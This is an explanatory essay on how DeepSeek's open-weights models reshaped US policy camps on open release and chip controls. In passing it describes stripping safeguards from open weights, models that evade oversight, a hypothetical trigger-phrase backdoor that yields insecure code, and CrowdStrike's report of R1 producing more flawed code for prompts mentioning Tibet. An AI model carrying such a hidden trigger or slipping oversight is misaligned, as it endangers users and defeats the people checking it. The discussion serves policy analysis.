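# How the DeepSeek releases realigned the camps on open-weights AI

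## Open weights, chip controls and the camps before January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model close in ability to the best American ones, and let anyone download it. Americans had been arguing about that kind of open release for about two years. China hawks, the officials, legislators and analysts whose first aim in AI policy is to keep the United States ahead of China and free of dependence on it, mostly distrusted open release. So did many safety advocates, who want above all to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether from deliberate misuse or from systems that escape human control. Open-source advocates, who include developers, companies, investors and civil groups, wanted to keep the freedom to publish models. Because R1 was both Chinese and openly released, each camp had to decide which of its views to keep. The dispute continued into 2026,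 when another Chinese model, Kimi K3, raised it again. Understanding it requires knowing what publishing a model involves and what each camp believed at the end of 2024.

### What publishing a model's weights does

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetical operations. The weights are the numbers that govern those operations. The outputs are meaningless before training, when an algorithm adjusts the weights repeatedly, over trillions of fragments of text, until the outputs become useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the weights are the valuable part of a model. Developers often publish the architecture, or competitors can work it out, but producing the weights of a leading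 model takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a website or a programming interface, while the developer of an open-weights model posts the weights for download. The fullest official account of the consequences is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data, for far less than it costs to train one from scratch. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or a bank need not send confidential records to the developer. But they can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. People get around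 the safeguards of closed models too, usually with cleverly worded prompts, but the developer of a closed model can watch for those prompts and respond.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of an open-weights model can ask hosting sites to stop further downloads but cannot revoke the copies people already hold. Restrictions on who may use a model are also hard to enforce once the file is out, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in 2023. The French company Mistral made no attempt to keep control of its Mixtral 8x7B model and released it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party can withdraw a file.

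Many people call all open-weights models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a steward of the standards for open-source software, reserves the term for AI systems that outsiders can use, study, modify and share in full. Developers must therefore also release the training code and the training data or, where the law forbids sharing the data, a full description of them. The organisation published its first official definition in October 2024, and Meta rejected it immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* explained that Meta's Llama models do not meet the definition because the company does not disclose its training data. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) classifies DeepSeek's models as open weights too. The distinction hardly matters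 for the security argument, since weights are enough to run a model and remove its safeguards. It matters more for claims about public scrutiny, because outsiders who cannot see the data cannot fully check how a model came to behave as it does.

### What the chip controls restrict

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and certain machines for making them, to China. Its stated purpose was to keep Chinese military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI for uses such as weapons design, electronic warfare and mass surveillance. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to more countries, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China and other states of concern. In December 2024 it added more kinds of manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips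 need to work at scale. These controls restrict hardware, but model weights can be sent abroad as a file, and NTIA warned that a country able to download a strong model could have one without making the same investment in semiconductors. R1 would soon make it urgent to establish how well the controls worked even for their stated purpose.

### Three camps

| Camp | Aim | Factual belief | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
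| China hawks | Keep the United States ahead of China | American open models give Chinese developers and the Chinese military abilities they would otherwise have to build | Limit chip exports; be wary of publishing the strongest American models |
| Safety advocates | Prevent severe harm from misuse or loss of control | Dangerous capabilities are coming, and nobody can recall published weights | Test before release; withhold the weights of the most capable models; limit who gets large numbers of chips |
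| Open-source advocates | Spread the power to build, study and change AI | Open models bring large benefits, and nobody has shown that they add much risk | Leave developers free to publish |

The hawks got their most concrete evidence in November 2024. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. The researchers came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They had tuned the model to gather and process intelligence, and wrote that later versions might serve strategic planning and command decisions. Two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company described using Llama 2 for training in airborne electronic warfare. Meta's terms forbade military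 use, and a Meta director called the army's use unauthorised, but the company had few ways to enforce those terms on a model anyone could download.

This was thin evidence of a military gain. The ChatBIT team used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". The team claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but didn't explain how it had measured performance, and Reuters could not confirm what the system could do. Pineau had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the lack of evidence supports her view. The hawks' stronger argument was that Chinese military researchers were working with American models and a licence had not stopped them. Four months earlier, NTIA had described the wider worry that foreign developers could use American open models instead of paying to train their own, and spend the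 money on products, talent or military applications. Many of those models were more advanced than most closed models built abroad, including in rival states.

Safety advocates worried more that anyone could download an open model than about which country did. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) wrote in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, "A poor access decision made anywhere creates risks everywhere." The risk also lasts indefinitely, and once people run a model privately, nobody can see who is using it or for what. Advocates feared that models could automate cyberattacks, evade human oversight, or help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons.

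That case rested on a forecast. In July 2024 NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave someone trying to make such weapons more help than public internet sources did. But evidence of danger might arrive only after a developer had published the dangerous model. Kembery and colleagues therefore wanted companies to test how each form of access changes what a model can be made to do before taking an irreversible step, and to consider reversible alternatives, such as letting outsiders fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers. They also considered the harms of excessive caution, including concentrated power and slower safety research.

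Open-source advocates responded with an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 authors from universities, non-profits and companies including Meta and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, surveyed seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons. They found that past studies had mostly failed to measure this added risk. For instance, a study showing that a model can explain how to make a pathogen reveals little unless the study also checks what a search engine would have supplied. They set this largely unmeasured risk against benefits that follow from how open weights work. Small firms can build products without depending on one supplier. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model that no company can retire, and outside auditors can examine it directly. People other than the developer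 also get a say in what a model may do.

Some of those authors worked for companies with a commercial stake in openness, but they described their findings carefully. They had found weak evidence of added risk, which is different from evidence that the risk is low, and they expected the evidence to change as models improved. Their quarrel with safety advocates was partly over the burden of proof. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before making an irreversible choice, but also before forbidding something whose benefits are visible and whose harms are conjectural. Civil-liberties groups also objected on legal grounds. In a letter to Congress about a bill on AI exports, the ACLU (2024) cited *Junger v. Daley*, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and argued that controls on whole AI models might also violate the First Amendment.

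### Two agreements and the belief beneath them

Hawks and safety advocates had different fears but could support the same two proposals. Both appear in a report that the State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI in November 2022 for $250,000. According to TIME, Gladstone recommended that authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. It also called for tighter controls on the making and export of AI chips, and for federal funding of research on making advanced AI safer. A co-author told VentureBeat that being able to experiment with open models helps safety and security, but thought the risks would outweigh the rewards as models grew more powerful. One consultant's report doesn't prove that the two camps were allied, but it does show how easily their concerns fitted into one programme.

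Hawks supported chip controls for military reasons, while safety advocates wanted fewer organisations to be able to train the largest models and more time to study each generation before the next one spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave both reasons when it extended the controls in January 2025. It wanted to keep the most advanced models from countries of concern, and to understand each generation's risks more fully and have safety measures ready before those models spread around the world. The agreement on chips also depended on the agreement on weights, because limits on hardware hold a rival back only as long as nobody gives it a trained model.

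Caution about open release rested on the belief that the most dangerous capabilities would stay rare if American developers held back. This belief had some basis, since the best downloadable models were mostly American, as far as officials could tell. The bureau also held that nobody could train a model beyond the existing frontier without advanced chips, which foreign developers were getting from producers that relied on American technology. The hawks' argument required only that China be unable to build an equivalent model on its own, while the safety advocates' argument required every capable developer, in every country, to refrain from publishing one.

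Officials and analysts had doubted both versions well before R1. NTIA noted that if other countries able to build such models did not restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. It also expected open models to match the leading closed ones within months or years. William Hannas, an analyst of Chinese AI at Georgetown University, told Pomfret and Pang that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", given how closely Chinese and American scientists worked together. Even the bureau expected foreign developers to keep offering stronger models, so it tried to control only the frontier. The officials were defending a head start, which is more modest than scarcity and easier to lose.

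### People who did not fit

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was a hawk who took care not to threaten open models. In May 2024 he introduced the ENFORCE Act with John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Susan Wild, a Democrat. The select committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Bill to Stop Adversaries from Gaining Access* (2024) described the bill's purpose as giving the Commerce Department authority to control exports of AI systems. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, McCaul promised that the controls would apply to closed systems without "affecting open-source models".

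Others understood the bill differently. The CyberWire reported that it would remove the obstacles that kept the department from regulating exports of open-source AI, and the ACLU opposed it partly because it covered entire models. McCaul's promise is therefore poor evidence of what the act would have done, but it suggests that he, a leading hawk, saw no need to choose between chip controls and open American models.

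Inside the government, NTIA was also already making a strategic argument for openness. It reasoned that if foreign developers built on American open models, software, skills and norms would develop around American technology, and developing countries would have less reason to adopt a rival's. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) welcomed this argument, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was by then linking open models to security as well as economic opportunity. In 2024, though, influence abroad was one of many benefits cited for open models, and few people treated it as the main reason to publish one.

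### The rules at the start of 2025

President Biden ordered the Commerce Department in October 2023 to study open weights and recommend a policy. The department's NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report that July. It considered restricting publication, monitoring the risks, and promoting openness. It adopted the marginal-risk test and added that a new release should be compared with the open models already in circulation, because a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

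NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions on open weights were warranted, or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to allow publication for now. Meanwhile, officials were to track how long open models took to match closed ones, set risk thresholds, and restrict access if a model crossed them. This gave open-source advocates the result they wanted and safety advocates a procedure for revisiting it. The procedure was weak because, as NTIA admitted, the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and because officials could not recall a model's weights if they discovered only after publication that it had crossed a threshold.

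The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this compromise into its AI Diffusion rule, which took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence for advanced chip exports to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers and places. It also controlled model weights for the first time, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a scale that officials associated with the next generation of models. The bureau would presume against granting licences to export these weights to most destinations, but companies based in the United States and eighteen partners could use an exception if they met security conditions.

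The rule exempted published weights at any size. The bureau knew of no open model above the threshold, judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, and held that for now the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. It also exempted every closed model less powerful than the strongest open one, since an adversary would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. This exemption applied no matter who had published the open model or where, so a strong enough open release from a Chinese laboratory would loosen American controls on American closed models without the bureau's approval.

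## What DeepSeek released and what it showed

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion rule. By the end of the month, the simple story was that a little-known Chinese company had matched the best American AI for about $6 million, despite American chip controls, and had given the result away. That story combined separate claims about the model's quality, cost and openness, and about the chips DeepSeek used. The evidence differs for each claim, and so do the consequences for the camps. For instance, R1's quality and openness cast doubt on the hope that American restraint could keep dangerous capabilities rare, whatever the model had cost.

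### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

R1 began as V3, a general-purpose language model that DeepSeek had released on 26 December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which much of the network is divided into separate blocks of weights, the experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes a small router that picks eight of 256 experts for each token, while shared weights process every token. Because V3 uses so few of its weights at a time, it is much cheaper to train and run than its full size suggests.

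A mixture-of-experts model works badly if its router keeps sending most tokens to the same few experts. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's engineers relied mainly on a small adjustable number for each expert, which they lowered when the expert was overloaded and raised when it was underused. They also compressed the record of earlier text that the model consults as it writes, did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and had chips exchange data while still calculating. Most of this built on earlier work. In *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) traced the use of mixtures of experts in language models back to a Google translation system of 2020, and concluded that V3's architecture followed from earlier research.

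R1 adds the ability to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek's version came four months later with a published method, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained V3 by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. They chose problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with a definite answer or code that must pass tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the algorithm scored every attempt against the others in its group:

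advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the right attempts more likely. The usual method needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going. Comparing attempts with one another makes the second model unnecessary.

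The first product of this training, R1-Zero, learned without any worked solutions written by people. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew longer, with more checking and backtracking. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained on several thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

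### How near the frontier R1 was

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, OpenAI's leading publicly available reasoning model at the time. The V3 column shows how much the extra training added.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics, %) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics, %) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
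| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, %) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing, %) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but was a little behind in science and well behind in recalling facts. DeepSeek measured R1's scores itself and took o1's from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Guo and colleagues removed test questions from the training data but acknowledged that rephrased versions could have remained. Some outside support came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model in a ranking adjusted for writing style.

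The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis was impressed but more sceptical. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) accepted that R1's reasoning matched o1's, but complained that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did not lead. That complaint is too strong for DeepSeek's revised paper, which includes several tests that o1 won. Their better point was that OpenAI had already shown results for o3, a considerably stronger model, so R1 was not as close to OpenAI's best model as it was to the best one people could use.

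Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, similarly judged in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older but still trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in practical programming. He and Patel's team both explained R1's quick arrival by saying that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small sums still bought large gains, and that any company with a strong base model could catch up for a while. Both expected the gap to widen again once the leaders spent more. Even by these assessments, the first claim holds up well: a Chinese laboratory was months behind the American leaders, and in some fields level with what they had released.

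### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure comes from a short calculation in the V3 report. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had made for China to fit under the first version of the export controls. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text that the model can handle took another 119,000, and the finishing stage took 5,000. DeepSeek then assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

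2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states directly below this figure that it covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries, data collection, and the cost of buying and housing the chips. These are large omissions. According to Patel and colleagues, one of V3's main innovations, the compressed record of earlier text, took a team several months to develop. They estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with a further $944 million to operate them. The $2 rental price is also a convention, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres.

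In January 2025, DeepSeek gave no figure for the additional cost of training R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was silent because the true number would reveal how many chips it had. A later revision of the R1 paper gave 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, for reinforcement learning and data preparation. If that figure is right, the suspicion was misplaced, but the figure is again DeepSeek's own count of its successful runs.

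Much of the excitement came from comparing $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. That compares one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, which would make V3 several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. The gap was wider with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, one of the leading American open models of 2024. Stanford's AI Index put its computing cost at about $170 million, roughly thirty times V3's. The ratio is rough because Stanford's number is an outside estimate and DeepSeek's comes from the company. V3 also outperformed the Llama model on most of DeepSeek's tests.

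R1 was also cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a million tokens of input and $2.19 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Part of the difference may have been commercial strategy, as Patel's team thought DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month earlier and attracted none of the attention.

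### Whether the saving was unusual

AI models of a given quality get cheaper to train every year, as developers find better methods and buy better chips. Amodei argued that V3 fitted this trend. He supposed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year before should cost a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by about a factor of two in the training cost needed to reach its level. That halves the expected cost again:

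¼ × ½ = ⅛

An eightfold saving would therefore have been normal. V3's saving over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably no larger than that, so Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

Amodei presented both inputs as guesses. He introduced the fourfold rate with "I'd guess", and the published estimate he started from, in a 2020 paper by his own team, was only about 1.68-fold a year. His guess is reasonable, because the older figure omits gains from hardware and engineering efficiency, and Patel and colleagues also cited estimates of about fourfold. The twofold shortfall has less support. Amodei introduced it with "let's say" and called it generous to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own tests put V3 roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost.

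The answer depends on these choices. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was a little over five times cheaper, which falls short of an eightfold trend. But if V3 was as good as Sonnet, the trend predicts only a fourfold saving, and DeepSeek beat it. Amodei also had interests at stake, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter chip controls. His calculation shows that V3's cost could have fit the existing trend, but it can't show that DeepSeek did nothing unusual. He did acknowledge one difference, that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

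### What DeepSeek opened and what it kept

Openness is the easiest of the four claims to verify, because anyone can download the files. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that lets people use, change and sell the work. The company also let customers of its paid service train their own models on R1's outputs. Since other firms could host R1 too, the cost of renting hardware limited what anyone could charge for it.

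DeepSeek's announcement called R1 "fully open-source", but R1 does not meet that standard because the company described the training data only in outline. It named web pages and e-books as sources for V3 and listed categories of problems for R1. The missing detail mattered later, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying.

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek took four open models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, and trained them on the 800,000 samples prepared for R1. According to DeepSeek's model card for R1, the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, against 63.6% for o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. Even the version with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%, against 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model.

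These small models did as much as R1 itself to spread the new ability. Few people have the hardware to run a model of 671 billion weights, but many can run one a hundredth of that size. The recipe needed only a set of R1's outputs and an ordinary open model, so other developers could repeat it. Neither DeepSeek nor any government could later withdraw R1 or this cheap way of making more strong reasoning models.

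### Which chips DeepSeek used

The claim that DeepSeek did all this under chip controls is true in a limited sense. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, which the controls kept out of China, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This helps explain why DeepSeek's engineers worked so hard on communication between chips. American rules allowed sales of the H800 to China until October 2023, so the company could have bought the cluster for V3 legally.

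DeepSeek also had far more chips than the 2,048 in that cluster, though how many is in dispute. Its parent company, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in 2021, before any restrictions. Patel and colleagues estimated that the two companies shared access to about 50,000 chips of the newer Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were apparently H20s, which Nvidia designed for China after the rules tightened and which are less suited to training. Early reports had misreported the estimate as "50,000 H100s", which would have been much more powerful. Amodei repeated that version in interviews and later corrected it.

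Amodei took the breakdown from SemiAnalysis and warned that nobody could be certain of it, so his essay is not a second source for the total. If the count is right, he guessed, DeepSeek's stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of what the large American AI companies had. The H100s are the most contentious part of the count, since no exporter could legally have sold them to China. Nvidia described DeepSeek's work as fully compliant with the controls. So DeepSeek had worked with a chip that the rules once allowed and probably had a large stock of chips, contrary to the popular picture of a small team making do with very little hardware.

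### The reaction of 27 January

Share prices hardly moved for a week after R1's release, until investors sold on Monday 27 January. The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff* reported that DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store by that day. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%, cutting the company's value by $593 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street's history and more than double the previous record. Nusca (2025) noted that Nvidia had gained nearly $3 trillion in value over the previous three years.

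The usual explanation is that investors took DeepSeek's low costs to mean that AI would need fewer chips. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, examined that explanation by comparing the episode with the Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga measured how prices changed over a few days around each release.

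| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not available | −17.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. In 2025 suppliers of computing power lost value, while Meta, a large buyer of it, gained slightly. In 2026 the worst losses were among other Chinese developers of open models. Taboga connected this difference to price. R1 came with a claim that frontier AI could be far cheaper, whereas Moonshot charged nearly as much for Kimi K3 as American companies did for their best models. Investors could read R1 as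 news about the demand for chips, and Kimi K3 as news of another competitor for existing sellers.

Taboga called this an interpretation. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not try to separate these influences, which could have pushed prices either way, so the models' effect may have been larger or smaller than the falls. The choice of days is also partly arbitrary. Zhipu and MiniMax have no figures for 2025, so these data cannot show whether R1 would have hurt them too.

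The timing is another reason to doubt the usual explanation. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure when it released V3, a month before the sell-off on 27 January. R1's quality was newer, as was the success of the app, which let millions of people try the model and watch its reasoning. If investors did expect demand for chips to fall, they were wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. But the size of the sell-off made R1 front-page news, and people in Washington who had ignored V3 now had to take a position on R1.

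### DeepSeek's models after R1

DeepSeek kept releasing models, though none caused a comparable shock. DeepSeek (2026) lists updates to V3 and R1 in spring 2025, V3.1 that August, V3.2 in December, and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The official version of V4 Pro, the stronger V4 model, followed on 13 August. The company told Reuters that it performed much better as an agent, meaning on tasks that a model carries out over many steps.

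The most careful outside measurement comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) tested the preview of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested about two months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them unpublished. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but scored 44% against 78% on translating software from one programming language to another.

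CAISI is not a disinterested judge, because it has a mandate to assess the AI of American adversaries. NIST explained this mandate when it published an earlier evaluation that also found DeepSeek behind. However, CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, which rules out choosing them to make DeepSeek look bad. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

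In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion weights, again under the MIT licence. On the company's benchmarks it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that early outside evidence suggested good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. CAISI's experience with V4 Pro is a reason to prefer the outside evidence to the company's benchmarks.

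By then DeepSeek was one of several Chinese companies publishing models of this quality. Just before Kimi K3 appeared, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weights model on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It scored about five points below the best closed model.

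## Why China hawks split between excluding Chinese models and competing with them

The hawks' case against open release had depended on China being unable to build an equivalent model, and DeepSeek had built one. Withholding American weights could still delay a rival at the frontier, but it could no longer keep models of R1's quality out of China. Chinese weights were also entering American products. Within two weeks of R1's release, Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model to their cloud customers.

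Some hawks wanted to exclude Chinese models from government systems, or from the whole country. Others wanted to compete by encouraging American companies to publish open models good enough that developers would have little reason to choose Chinese ones. A government can do both by refusing to buy Chinese models while promoting American ones. The two approaches conflict when a rule aimed at China also stops Americans from publishing, as the first bill in Congress would have.

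### Hawley's decoupling bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on 29 January, two days after the fall in technology shares. His office's announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, named DeepSeek and described the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity". Starting 180 days after it became law, the bill would have banned imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exports of AI technology or intellectual property to China. It would also have barred Americans from doing AI research with Chinese companies, universities and laboratories, and from investing in Chinese AI development.

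Anyone who wilfully broke the import or export ban would have faced the criminal penalties in existing export-control law, which 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* listed as up to 20 years in prison, a fine of $1 million, or both. Forbidden research would have carried separate fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for an individual. Offenders would also have lost their federal contracts and grants, and the government could have sued them for three times its losses.

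404 Media's headline is accurate only if a download counts as an import. That is a natural reading, but the bill defines "export" but not "import", and the Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write the detailed rules. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, accepted the broad reading and called the bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China. Ben Brooks, a research fellow at Harvard, similarly called it "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI", as quoted in Futurism.

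The export ban threatened open-source developers as much as the import ban did. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) explained that if an American researcher posted code publicly and a Chinese university downloaded it, the researcher would have exported it under the bill. The same reasoning applies to weights. A company can't publish a model to everyone except China, so the bill would have made it close to impossible to release the American open models that other hawks were about to ask for.

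The import ban would have covered software that almost every AI developer uses. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, and NumPy, which handles much of the underlying arithmetic, both contain code from engineers at Chinese organisations. Gupta and Reddie pointed out that closed products such as ChatGPT almost certainly depend on these libraries too. The bill also defined AI broadly enough to include nearly any program that uses computation to determine an outcome or collect data.

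Their figures on joint research don't show that Americans seek out these partnerships more often, as they inferred. They reported that 19% of American AI publications have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese ones have an American co-author. Both percentages describe the same joint papers, and they differ because China publishes more papers in total. The difference does mean that a ban would have affected a larger share of American research than of Chinese research.

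Gupta and Reddie expected the bill to fail without heavy changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists one sponsor and no action after the Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Hawley already distrusted open release before R1, so the bill did not mark a change of mind. In 2023 he and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticise Meta for letting its first LLaMA model spread.

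### Why banning the app differs from banning the weights

Other officials started more narrowly, by barring DeepSeek from government-owned devices. Texas did so at the end of January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. These orders were mainly a response to DeepSeek's app, which exposes users to different risks than the published weights do, although the two contain closely related models.

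| Risk | DeepSeek's own app or service | Weights running on an American machine |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Users' questions go to DeepSeek's servers | The weights cannot send data; the software around them could, but the operator controls it |
| Censorship | Comes from training and from filters in the service | The trained part remains; users can test for it and retrain the model |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and DeepSeek can change the model at any time | Possible, but the file stays the same and outsiders can study it |
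| Dependence | DeepSeek can raise prices or end access | Existing copies keep working; better versions still come from China |

An app ban deals well with the first risk, because the app sends whatever people type to a company under Chinese jurisdiction, which can keep it. But a hospital that runs R1 on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing, so banning the weights would do little more to protect its records and might push it towards an outside service that does receive them.

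Censorship is harder to keep out, because some of it is in the weights. R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics or gives official answers to them, even when it runs outside China. But because DeepSeek published the weights, outsiders can retrain the model, which they couldn't do with a closed one. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

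Hidden behaviour is the best reason to exclude the weights as well as the app. A developer could in principle train a model to write sound code for most users and insecure code when a particular phrase appears. Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the weights, and tests find it only if someone happens to try the right phrase. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reported a related effect in November 2025. It ran R1's published weights on programming tasks and found serious security flaws in about 19% of the results. When the prompt placed the work at an industrial site in Tibet, the share rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, but an app ban would not have protected people who ran the weights themselves.

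Dependence is mostly a commercial problem. A company that has built its products around Chinese models will want the next version, and the developer may decide not to publish one, although DeepSeek cannot switch off a copy of R1 that has already been downloaded. Competition could help most with this risk, because good American open models would let companies avoid it by choice, while a ban would force them to.

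### From a House report to a Pentagon ban

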